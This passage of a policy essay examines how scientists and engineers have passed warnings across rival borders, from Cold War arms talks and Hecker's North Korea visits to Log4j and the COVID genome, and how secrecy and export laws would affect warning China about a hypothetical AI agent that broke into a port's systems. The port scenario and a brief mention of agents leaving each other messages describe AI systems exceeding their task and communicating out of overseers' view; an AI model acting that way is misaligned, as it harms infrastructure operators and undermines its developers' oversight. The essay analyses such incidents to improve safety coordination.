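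Soviet leaders may also have had other reasons to sign. By 1972 they wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and they could hear the argument against missile defences from American officials. If their technical advisers had already decided that the defences would not work, they lost almost nothing by giving them up. Rani thinks this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's, in which some advisers were still hopeful and the scientists' argument made the difference. It is similarly unclear how much the scientists' talks influenced Soviet decisions in the 1980s. Around 1980, some three years before President Reagan proposed a space-based shield against missiles, a Soviet review rejected a plan for interceptors in orbit as too costly and too vulnerable, according to an article that Richard Garwin, an American physicist, co-wrote. The review, in which Velikhov took part, gave Soviet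 leaders some reason to be sceptical of such shields before his committee of scientists advised them not to copy Reagan's. But Velikhov may have picked up some of his own scepticism from Americans.

Many accounts of the end of the Cold War leave out the scientists. In the version that Abrams calls conservative mythology, Reagan's military spending threatened the Soviet Union with bankruptcy and forced Gorbachev to change course. Economic trouble could explain why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but it explains less well why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan.

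The other main objection is that governments used the scientists to send messages they had already chosen. Soviet officials certainly tried to. When American scientists visited in 1983, a son of the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, arrived with television cameras, and the Americans asked Velikhov to get rid of them. Velikhov had von Hippel present the conclusions of scientific conferences to Gorbachev in 1986 and 1987, although more senior people were available. Von Hippel suspects that his title helped, because a Soviet reader might take the chairman of the Federation of American Scientists for the head of all American scientists. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, made a small meeting between Gorbachev and the scientists its headline story one day, and von Hippel believes Gorbachev was trying to win over Soviet hardliners.

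But a scientist whom a leader uses can still matter. If Gorbachev needed a respectable foreigner to help him win an argument in Moscow, von Hippel's visit helped him even if it taught him nothing. Gorbachev already wanted to stop testing, so the visit could not have given him that wish. Rani reaches much the same conclusion about the missile treaty, in which scientists helped leaders towards a policy the leaders already had reasons to favour.

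Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, observes that as the Soviet system loosened after 1989, scientists became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get the government to adopt them. In a centralised state, few advisers can reach the leader, but those who do are talking to the person who decides. Chinese researchers with friends in a ministry may have the same advantage, though they could lose it suddenly.

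Rani chose Pugwash because it looked unusually successful, so the typical dialogue probably achieves less. Even Pugwash seems to have conveyed arguments more than facts. Rani found no evidence that the two governments used it to tell each other about their missile defence plans or capabilities, which is the use closest to a warning.

### What Hecker saw in North Korea

North Korea used a private scientist to convey information. In January 2004 John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who had dealt with North Korean officials for years, took a small unofficial group to Pyongyang. The group included Siegfried Hecker, who had stepped down as director of Los Alamos in 1997, as its nuclear expert, and two staff members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. North Korea had expelled international inspectors about a year earlier, and outsiders could only guess what had happened since at its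 nuclear centre at Yongbyon.

Hecker saw that the pool there, which had held about 8,000 spent fuel rods, was empty. His hosts then handed him a thick glass jar that they said contained plutonium metal. He had no instruments, so he held it in a gloved hand. It was fairly heavy, and slightly warm in a cold building, as plutonium would be. He testified in public to the Senate committee on 21 January, thirteen days after the visit. He thought North Korea could probably make plutonium metal, but he had seen nothing to convince him it could build a bomb.

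In November 2010 he went back with Lewis and Robert Carlin, a former State Department analyst. This time their guides showed them a hall and said it held 2,000 working centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. North Korea had denied for years that it had an enrichment programme. Hecker said the plant's sophistication stunned him, but he could not confirm that the machines were running, and his hosts did not let him take photographs. He told the White House privately within days and published a report eight days after the visit.

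In 2004 the North Koreans told the visiting group that they wanted to be transparent, but they presumably also chose a former head of Los Alamos because they wanted American officials to take their nuclear programme seriously. Those officials would find it hard to dismiss someone who had run the laboratory and handled plutonium himself. Because he held no office, North Korea could also show him the plant without readmitting inspectors or making any promise to the United States.

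Hecker's news from Yongbyon took days to reach Washington, whereas the full story of the plutonium in Kazakhstan had taken years to come out. He already knew whom to call, American officials badly wanted the information, and his hosts, who decided what he saw, wanted him to pass it on. A company or government admitting to an accident might instead want a visiting expert to see as little as possible.

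### Access and a willing listener

The most successful relay from scientists to heads of government in these years began in October 1991, at a Washington workshop held by the NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists on what to do with surplus Soviet weapons. Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, spent much of the meeting smoking in the corridor. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached him there and suggested that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from unwanted warheads and sell it as fuel for American power stations.

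Mikhailov liked the plan, and Neff publicised it in the *New York Times*. In February 1992 President Yeltsin raised a uranium sale with President Bush at Camp David. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, objected that the United States already had enough weapons-grade uranium. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, replied that it could be diluted for civilian use. Scowcroft knew this partly because Velikhov had briefed him, according to Jeffrey Hughes, a former American official who told the story while interviewing von Hippel for Columbia University. Over two decades, the eventual deal turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads into fuel.

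Neff's idea had advocates close to the top in both countries. Russia wanted it because it needed the money, and the Americans because they were afraid that unpaid nuclear workers would sell the uranium to somebody else. In 1986 the scientists had the same kind of access in Moscow, through Velikhov, but nobody comparable in the White House. After one of von Hippel's meetings with Gorbachev, his local newspaper in New Jersey asked whether he would meet Reagan too. He said he would be happy to, but doubted that the president would be interested.

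A warning about AI would have to go through someone like Velikhov or Scowcroft, whom an official already trusts and whose call the official will answer at night. On the American side, someone like Wiesner or Kissinger would suit this role better than most engineers at AI companies, who may know the system's logs thoroughly but know no one in government. Each side probably needs two people, one who understands the incident and one who can reach a decision-maker.

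Making officials want to listen is harder. Von Hippel and his colleagues conceded in July 2026 that the present governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists. Officials may be more receptive to facts, since those who agreed in September to an incident channel presumably want to know about serious accidents. In the port case, a Chinese official would want the times and addresses of the intrusion, which the port's staff could use at once. But if superiors had already decided to treat the intrusion as an attack, the official might have little use for the rest of the message, which said that nobody had meant any harm.

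## What happened when technical people warned across a border

Cold War scientists mostly carried arguments across the border, and these lost little if they arrived a month late. Technical facts can be more urgent. Norway once notified Russia of a rocket launch, but the Russian radar crews who needed the notice apparently never saw it. The United States and Russia later put officers in one room to catch false missile alarms. A Chinese virologist in 2020 and a Chinese engineer in 2021 sent urgent information abroad without waiting for their government, which is closer to what an AI engineer warning a foreign counterpart would be doing.

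### A letter from Oslo

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three scientific rockets it expected to be launched from Andøya, in the north of the country. The letter gave a launch window of 15 January to 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon, and included coordinates for ships showing where the spent stages would fall. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their governments and said no reply was necessary.

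One of the three was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket carrying instruments to study the upper atmosphere. It took off towards the North Pole on 25 January 1995, on a path that peaked at about 1,500 kilometres and crossed the view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. The radar could detect little beyond height and speed, which looked like those of a Trident, the nuclear missile that American submarines carry. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Russian research group, an attacker could also have used that path to blind Russia's radars before a larger strike. By all indications, Russia's early-warning system raised an alarm.

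A letter had given Russia five weeks' notice of the launch, but accounts differ on who received it. According to the Nuclear Museum, the letter probably never reached officials in Russia. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says in its history that Russia knew about the launch but nobody told the radar technicians. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, never received the notice. Someone may also have read the letter and considered the launch routine, because Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962 and the letter did not mention that this one was far bigger than the others or how high it would go.

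The next day President Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders can authorise a launch. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin only after the incident. Even if Yeltsin had used it, he could have sent at most a preliminary command, which opens the lines for a launch order but does not order a launch. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating, and Podvig thinks the basic routine is still in place.

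Norway's notice gained Russia no time, and the danger was smaller than the popular story suggests because Russian commanders could safely wait. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in a port can usually wait too, if its leaders choose to. Norway suffered no consequences for its failed warning and changed its notification procedures.

If the California company in the port case had written to the Chinese embassy in Washington, its letter, like Norway's, would have had to pass through several offices to reach the people working at screens in the port who needed it.

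### Russian officers in Colorado

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information about missile launches. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* reports that the two governments had barely prepared the agreement and still had to work out the essential details. They had reason to hurry because many computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers worried about what early-warning systems would do when 99 became 00.

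False alarms of this kind can leave only minutes to correct them. Podvig recounts that in January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked. He had not told his superiors, and the simulated Chinese missile attack went up the chain of command as a real alarm. A higher command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

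Politics nearly stopped the joint project. Russia pulled out in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and returned late that summer after much American persuasion. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000) reports that Russia had by then dropped an earlier proposal to have American officers in Moscow as well.

The temporary centre opened in December at an air force base in Colorado Springs. *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) reported that each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They received data from the American warning system, discussed any launch and could pass their findings to Moscow on a secure telephone line. The article also reported that officers in Russia could call their colleagues in Colorado if Russia's system failed.

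Nineteen Russian officers were at the centre on New Year's Eve. Staff there apparently saw Russian troops fire three short-range missiles into Chechnya, but there was no false alarm, so nobody knows how many minutes the arrangement would have saved in one. It did show that officers from the two countries could look at the same data around the clock, six months after Russia had been refusing all military contact.

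Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, wanted a permanent version in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), signed on 4 June, is unusually precise about what a warning should contain. For a ballistic missile, each side would report the launch time and area, the general class of missile, its direction, and the expected time and place of impact. The reports would arrive as close to real time as possible and would not name the satellite or radar that supplied the data. Each side would also report launches by third countries that the other might misread.

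A format like this would suit AI incidents because it sets in advance what a report contains and leaves out how the sender detected the event. It would also suit the emergency in a third country that Ruhl describes, since the memorandum covered other countries' missiles.

The joint US-Russian missile-warning centre was to occupy a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow, cost $7 million and be finished by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). But the memorandum left taxes and liability for later talks, and it barred construction until the two sides had settled who would pay for accidents. In about 2001 a Pentagon official, Philip Jamison, said Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the building work. He thought testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two sides agreed within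 two months, Fox News reported. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* later named cost-sharing and liability as the obstacles. An American Academy of Arts and Sciences study, *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, still described the centre as "non-operational", and it never opened.

A tax dispute is an odd reason to delay protection against accidental nuclear war, and it may have been partly an excuse. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, still thought the centre worth having. He estimated that the two countries' systems together would detect launches 20 to 70 percent better than either alone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*. Neither government could move the temporary centre's deadline, but officials could put off the permanent centre for another year without visible consequences.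 The new AI incident channel also has no deadline, and its essential details are about as unsettled as those of the 1998 agreement were.

### An email about Log4j

Log4j is free software that records what other programs do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, found that an attacker who got a certain kind of text into Log4j's records could run any code on the machine running it. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* identifies him.

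The dates below come from the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts.

| 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November | Chen emails Apache |
| 1 December | A technology company sees the earliest known use of the flaw, apparently someone testing Chen's sample code |
| 5–6 December | Apache's volunteers write a fix and post a trial version |
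| 9 December | A Chinese security firm discusses the flaw on WeChat, and Chen tells Apache |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fix |
| 13 December | Alibaba tells China's industry ministry |
| 22 December | News media report a penalty for Alibaba |

Chen wrote to Apache's published address for security reports and copied the committee that runs the project. He described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code, and attached screenshots and a working demonstration, so the volunteers could check his claim without knowing anything about him or trusting his employer.

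His email gave Apache's volunteers fifteen days before the flaw became public, and they released the fix a day after it did. It is hard to say how much this head start helped. The volunteers write their fixes in the open, and the Board suspects but could not confirm that whoever wrote the WeChat post worked out the flaw from the trial version. If so, the warning helped cause the leak. But the flaw was so simple to exploit that somebody else would probably have found it eventually, perhaps without telling anyone. Five days after it became public, one internet company was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. By July 2022 the Board had learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, although victims rarely have to report such attacks.

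The ministry penalized Chen's employer, Alibaba Cloud, for the order in which it had told people about the flaw, suspending it for six months as a partner in sharing information about cyber threats. Since September 2021 a Chinese rule had required companies to tell a product's maker about a flaw immediately and the authorities within two days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Board understood the rule to cover flaws in a company's own products, including products that contained Log4j, and calculated that Alibaba had reported 17 days late. Alibaba Cloud said that its engineer had followed industry norms, that it had not at first seen how severe the flaw was, and that it would improve its compliance, the South China Morning Post reported.

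When the Board asked about the case, an official at the Chinese embassy read out a ministry statement that called Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's makers "worthy of recognition". The ministry did not answer the question about a penalty, so the Board could not verify the reason for it. The reported suspension was fairly mild and applied to the company, but other Chinese companies could easily have learned from it to tell the ministry first. The Board feared that the suspension would discourage researchers from reporting flaws responsibly, and that the rule would let the Chinese government learn of flaws and use them before anyone had fixed them.

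Under the rule, if the California engineer also told the Chinese manufacturer of the port's control system which weakness the agent had used, the manufacturer would have two days to tell the ministry. The ministry might then know how to get into every other port with the same equipment, including ports abroad.

### A genome and a departing plane

By 2 January 2020 scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the genome of a new coronavirus that was making people in the city ill. Two other government laboratories had done so by 5 January. None published it, because the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Officials at the World Health Organization (WHO) were praising China in public while complaining in private that it told them too little. One official said China was passing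 on news 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. These details come from *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, also had the genome by 5 January. He wrote to the health authorities that the virus was probably infectious, but did not release the sequence. Foreign scientists soon learned that Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus, and they called on China to publish. On 11 January, Zhang was on a plane about to take off when Edward Holmes, an old friend at the University of Sydney, asked him over the phone whether he could share the sequence. Zhang wanted a minute to think. Holmes could hear a flight attendant telling Zhang to turn off his phone, according to AllSides' *A DNA Sequencing Revolution Helped Us Fight Covid*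 (2021).

Holmes then posted the sequence on virological.org, a website where researchers exchange notes about viruses. His post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), says that he is sharing it on behalf of a consortium led by Zhang. Laboratories could use the sequence at once to develop tests. Until then, scientists in Thailand who had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

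Three Chinese state institutions published their own sequences the next day. Zhang and Holmes therefore gave the world the genome at least a day sooner, and probably more, since the state laboratories seem to have published only because Zhang had. Some of them had already held the genome for more than a week. China then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed patient data, which suggests that it was not rushing to share information. The sequence could not show how easily the virus spread, and Chinese authorities did not publicly warn that people were infecting each other until 20 January.

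China's authorities closed Zhang's laboratory that month, but reports disagree about when. *Chinese scientist who first published COVID sequence stages protest* (Kang, 2024) reports that the country's top health official ordered it shut on 6 January, the day after Zhang's internal warning. ABC News' *Toxic*, which carries another Associated Press investigation, also places the order a day after the warning. But the South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* dates the order to 12 January, the day after publication. The laboratory was closed for "rectification", but the authorities gave no reason and did not answer four requests to reopen it. There may have been two orders. If the earlier date is right, Zhang's troubles began with a warning to his own government, before any foreigner had published anything.

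Zhang later lost a post at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and the authorities barred him from working with some of his former partners. In April 2024 guards locked him out of his laboratory, and he slept outside it in protest. The health centre that housed the laboratory blamed renovations and safety, so any link to his release of the genome in 2020 is uncertain. Holmes, however, told Kang that there had been "a campaign against him" ever since. Medical Xpress' *Chinese scientist who published COVID-19 virus sequence allowed back in his lab* (2024) reported that Zhang was let back in within days. He had also won prizes for publishing the genome, and Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab* calls the data instrumental in developing a vaccine.

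### Speed, standing arrangements and price

Sending the message was quick in both unofficial cases. Chen sent an email, and Zhang and Holmes spoke by phone. Deciding whether to send it took days in Zhang's case, and acting on it took days in Apache's. Norway sent its letter five weeks early, but it had no effect. If the California engineer has a friend's number in Shanghai, the call will probably be easy. But the engineer's company could spend days deciding whether to allow it, and the friend could spend days looking for someone at the port who will listen.

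It also helped that someone was already expecting such messages. Apache had a published address and people who read it, virologists had their website, and the officers in Colorado had no other duties that night. But nobody at Services Australia was expecting OpenAI's email. An AI company could copy Apache fairly cheaply by publishing an address for reports about dangerous systems, in English and Chinese, and paying someone to check it at night.

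That would work best for warnings that the recipient can test. Apache's volunteers could run Chen's demonstration, and any virologist could compare Zhang's genome with a patient's sample, but the recipient can't test the engineer's statement that nobody chose the port. Chen and Zhang also had no fault of their own to admit, because Chen had found a mistake in someone else's software and Zhang had sequenced a virus from someone else's patients. An engineer who has to say "our agent did this" will find it harder to get permission, and a security service will be more likely to see a motive for lying.

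In both unofficial cases, the sender's own government caused the trouble. Two cases from one country are weak evidence of how often this happens, and they are probably not typical, since a warning that annoyed nobody would not have made the news. They also don't show how Washington would treat an American who called Shanghai. But they do show that being right does not always protect the sender. Zhang's sequence was accurate, and the state's own laboratories published theirs a day later, but he still lost his post.

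Holmes was in Sydney, beyond the reach of the Chinese authorities, but Zhang had about a minute to make a decision that may have damaged his career. Colleagues who expect to exchange warnings could settle some of this beforehand, such as what each may pass on, to whom, and under whose name. In the port case, the friend in Shanghai might be in Zhang's position. The friend has broken no rule by answering the phone, but would have to explain to Chinese security officials why an American engineer had called about an attack they were still investigating.

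## What secrecy rules stop engineers from saying

Even if the California engineer has a friend's number in Shanghai, a drafted message and a manager who doesn't object, several laws still apply to the call, and the engineer and the friend are subject to different ones. Legislators wrote most of these laws with spies, arms dealers or business rivals in mind, and few address accidents.

### The American caller

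| American rule | Whom it binds | Who could allow the call |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Mainly people who have signed secrecy agreements with the government | The agency that classified the information |
| Export controls | Companies and individuals alike | The Commerce Department, by licence |
| Trade secrets and employment contracts | Employees and contractors | The company |
| Competition law | Competing companies | The Justice Department, which can say in advance that it would not object |

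Classification is probably the smallest obstacle in the port case. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The logs of a company's own test normally fall outside it, unless the company ran the test for a government agency or officials supplied secret material for it. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person. A developer whose model produced a workable warhead design might therefore break the law by describing the output to a foreign colleague, although the courts have never fully settled how far that rule binds private people.

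Export controls matter more, because under American rules a phone call can be an export. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of restricted items such as encryption software, as one of the documents academics may have to check before working with colleagues in a rival state. The regulations behind the list also restrict unpublished information needed to develop, produce or use those items. The bare facts of the port incident almost certainly don't qualify, since a time and an address wouldn't help anyone do that. The method the agent used to get in might qualify, because the list covers some hacking tools and the know-how behind them.

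The entries on hacking know-how exempt the exchange of necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with the people responsible for repairing the damage. The engineer could probably use this exemption to tell the port's security staff which weakness the agent had exploited. The engineer might need a licence to tell the friend in Shanghai the same thing, because the friend isn't responsible for the repairs. The sample warning set out earlier fits this rule, as it leaves out the weakness and asks the port to call the company's security desk.

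The rules also depend on where the friend works. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. Anything already public is exempt, so an engineer could read a published incident report to someone at the academy. But the engineer may need a licence to give the academy's researchers unpublished technical details that could legally be given to a port without one, even though the researchers are far more likely to understand them.

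Trade secret law and employment contracts restrict engineers far more than companies, which can disclose their own secrets. An engineer who calls without the company's consent could be fired and sued. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 also allows up to 15 years in prison for knowingly passing on a trade secret to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors would struggle to present an honest warning as theft, but they could at least identify a foreign beneficiary, since the state owns most big Chinese ports. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a secret to report a suspected crime, but only if they do so in confidence to an American official or a lawyer.

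California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar limit. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to foreigners. The port intrusion might not count as a critical incident anyway, because a loss of control must cause death or injury to qualify, and the agent hurt nobody.

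Competition law restricts these warnings less than company lawyers sometimes suggest. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and telling a rival that a test went wrong is not such an agreement. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The legal risk would arise if the two companies responded to a warning by agreeing to delay their next models, because a court could see that as an agreement to limit supply.

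The Logan Act of 1799 also forbids private Americans to deal with a foreign government in order to influence a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have used it twice and never won a conviction, but a cautious lawyer can still cite it as an objection when an engineer wants to tell Chinese officials that an intrusion was not anyone's policy.

American law seems to let a company send nearly everything in the sample warning, but to leave an employee who sends it without the company's permission open to legal action. Whoever sets up an informal channel therefore needs the employers' consent early, even if no company ever uses the channel itself.

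### The Chinese listener

The friend in Shanghai takes a legal risk by discussing the port at all. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, protects official state secrets as well as documents and data related to national security or national interests, and it doesn't define those interests. It also treats an intrusion into critical infrastructure by a spy organisation, or by people working with one, as espionage, and anyone who discovers espionage must report it promptly. If the security services already suspect American intelligence, the friend had better report a call in which an American admits to the intrusion.

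The duty to report the call might help the warning get through. A friend who reports it at once is safer than one who keeps quiet, and the message then goes straight to the officials investigating the port. Those officials will be trained to look for deception, though, and will probably ask about the friend first.

A friend in China takes a greater risk by answering the engineer than by listening. China's criminal law punishes anyone who supplies state secrets or intelligence to foreigners, with sentences of up to life in prison, or death where the harm is especially grave. Its courts read "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that bear on national security. The State Secrets Law, as revised from May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. The friend might commit a crime by telling the engineer that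 the port had found activity after noon, or that officials in Beijing were alarmed, though the engineer would badly need to know both.

China's export rules may apply to conversation too. *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), translated by Georgetown University's CSET, sets out how the commerce ministry decides which technologies have both civilian and military uses, and which foreigners may receive them. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, advise technology companies to ask whether "oral communications" could count as a transfer of controlled technology. If the friend's colleagues had seen their own model behave in the same way, describing it might need approval, just as it might on the American side. Companies must also tell the industry ministry about software flaws within two days. Given both rules, a careful Chinese researcher may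 prefer to reply only with thanks.

### Limits on travel

Chinese authorities have also made it harder for AI experts to meet foreigners in person. In 2025 they told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not forbid it. By May 2026 some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed sources. Before that, some AI engineers at private companies only had to report their travel plans. Officials chose people by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer, and it was unclear how many the rule covered. In late September The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the curbs now also covered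 the spouses and children of people whose work the state considers most important to its security.

A separate regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. Article 4, in a translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break export control or technology transfer rules in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens whose illegal acts abroad endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. A Chinese researcher who reveals too much to an American in an informal conversation abroad could fall under either provision.

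The order is narrower than the reported approval system. Song and Guan stress that the authorities may not use it against people merely for their occupation or employer, and that officials must give written reasons and explain how to appeal unless national security or a criminal investigation is involved. An AI warning would very likely fall under the national security exception. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that China could easily change what counts as a security offence, and that outsiders would learn how it used the power only from actual cases (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). A column by the Japanese company Timewell (2026) had found no reported use by 6 November, but this is weak evidence that there was none, and the people affected have good reasons to keep quiet.

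Travel limits keep engineers from meeting and building trust years before one of them needs to phone the other, though they don't prevent the call itself. American and Russian weapons scientists spent weeks working together on the same equipment before they trusted each other with anything awkward, and Chinese engineers who need approval for every trip will find that hard to do. Foreigners could visit China instead, as the Institute for Security and Technology's staff did in April. But AFP also reports that Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan in June. Washington calls the detention improper and Beijing defends it, and the case has probably made company lawyers more wary of such visits.

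### Why a useful warning gives something away

Some secrecy rules are clumsy, but governments also have a good reason for them, so an exemption for accidents may not fix the problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) sets out that reason in a formal model.

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree not to build weapons against each other, even though both would be better off settling their dispute on the same terms and saving the money. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. They argue that inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who checks that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage, and for some weapons no level of inspection does both.

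In the model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. Each round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success would be worth *G* to the cheater compared with having the deal collapse. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. The deal offers a reward for honesty worth at most *S*, which the cheater loses on being caught or on succeeding, since everyone can then see the new weapon. Leaving aside the discount that both states apply to future gains, a deal can hold only if

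(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and reduces the payoff by 1, the prize is worth 40, and the reward for honesty is 5. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3, and the condition holds only if the watching state would catch at least 56% of failed attempts. If spying alone catches 30%, the two states also need inspectors.

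Now let the inspectors raise detection to 80%, while what they see on the way makes an attack worth 2 more to their own government. That government will stick to the deal only if it keeps 2 of the 5 for itself, which leaves 3 to reward honesty. The expected loss from cheating falls to 0.82 × 3, or about 2.5, and the deal collapses. Even inspectors who caught every cheat would only just save it. (The numbers are invented, and this simplifies how Coe and Vaynman treat inspections.)

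The historical cases fit the pattern fairly well. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited the building of capital ships (the largest warships), which rivals could count by ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

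Warnings about AI involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale, since the agent's logs are both the best proof of an accident and a record of how the agent got in. As in the warship case, the engineer may be able to reveal less by using evidence the other side can already see. The port has its own record of the intrusion, so the engineer gives away almost nothing by listing times and addresses for the staff to check. But this proves only that the caller knows about the intrusion, which an attacker would know too. Showing that it was an accident requires the instruction the agent was following, which only the company has.

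Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the watching state may miss cheating but never sees cheating where there is none. The port's staff are making the second error, which matters most in this case, so American silence risks Chinese retaliation for an attack that never happened. A government that considered this risk would accept a little more exposure than the model implies. Officials who decide what to classify seldom have to consider it, because they are responsible for preventing leaks, while other officials handle crises.

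AI also looks like a hard case for the trade-off generally. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements between states are hardest where a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, so that inspectors must look closely, and where it runs through both the economy and the armed forces, so that looking closely exposes a great deal. A model that finds faults in a customer's software can find them in an enemy's, and the same few companies may serve both civilian and military customers. That is probably one reason a company would hesitate to show a foreign visitor even a failed test.

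### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. They protect against a thief or a rogue officer, and a country is safer if its enemy's weapons have them too. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them fitted to American weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described the idea in a speech at the University of Michigan, and American experts also passed the basic designs to the Soviets.

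In the 1990s China asked the United States for help with locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States refused, although it had earlier helped the Soviet Union with such locks and an unauthorised Chinese launch would have been as bad for Americans as a Soviet one. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) attributes the difference mainly to the technology. The early locks were simple devices that an expert could describe in a conversation. By the 1990s they were complex electronic systems built deep into the weapon, and some disabled it after too many wrong codes. Helping another country make one would have meant discussing how its warheads worked, and probably how American ones did.

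Much of the knowledge required is also tacit: engineers learn it by doing and can't fully write it down. Passing it on takes long joint work, in which each side must trust the other not to pry. American and Russian scientists had built that trust in the laboratories, and Ding finds that the United States shared complex safety and security technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007. The United States refused to share such technology with China and Pakistan, whose scientists had no comparable history with American scientists.

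Four cases are too few to rule out a political explanation. After 1991 the state of Russia's arsenal frightened Americans, because thousands of warheads were being moved and guards were going unpaid. China had far fewer warheads and generally stored them apart from its missiles, so refusing probably seemed to carry little risk. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers also worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have made an accident more likely overall. But politics alone can't easily explain why the United States told the Soviets about the locks within months of the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were near their worst.

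If Ding is right, it makes sense to divide AI warnings by how hard they are to explain. "We left the test connected to the internet" is like the lock of 1962, because a stranger can act on it after one phone call. OpenAI's account of agents that began leaving each other messages, apparently because the company had trained other agents to work in teams, is closer to the locks of the 1990s. That warning is easy to pass on, but a developer who wanted to know whether its own training would have the same effect would need to ask many follow-up questions, and the answers would come steadily closer to revealing OpenAI's methods.

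### Keeping to incidents and procedures

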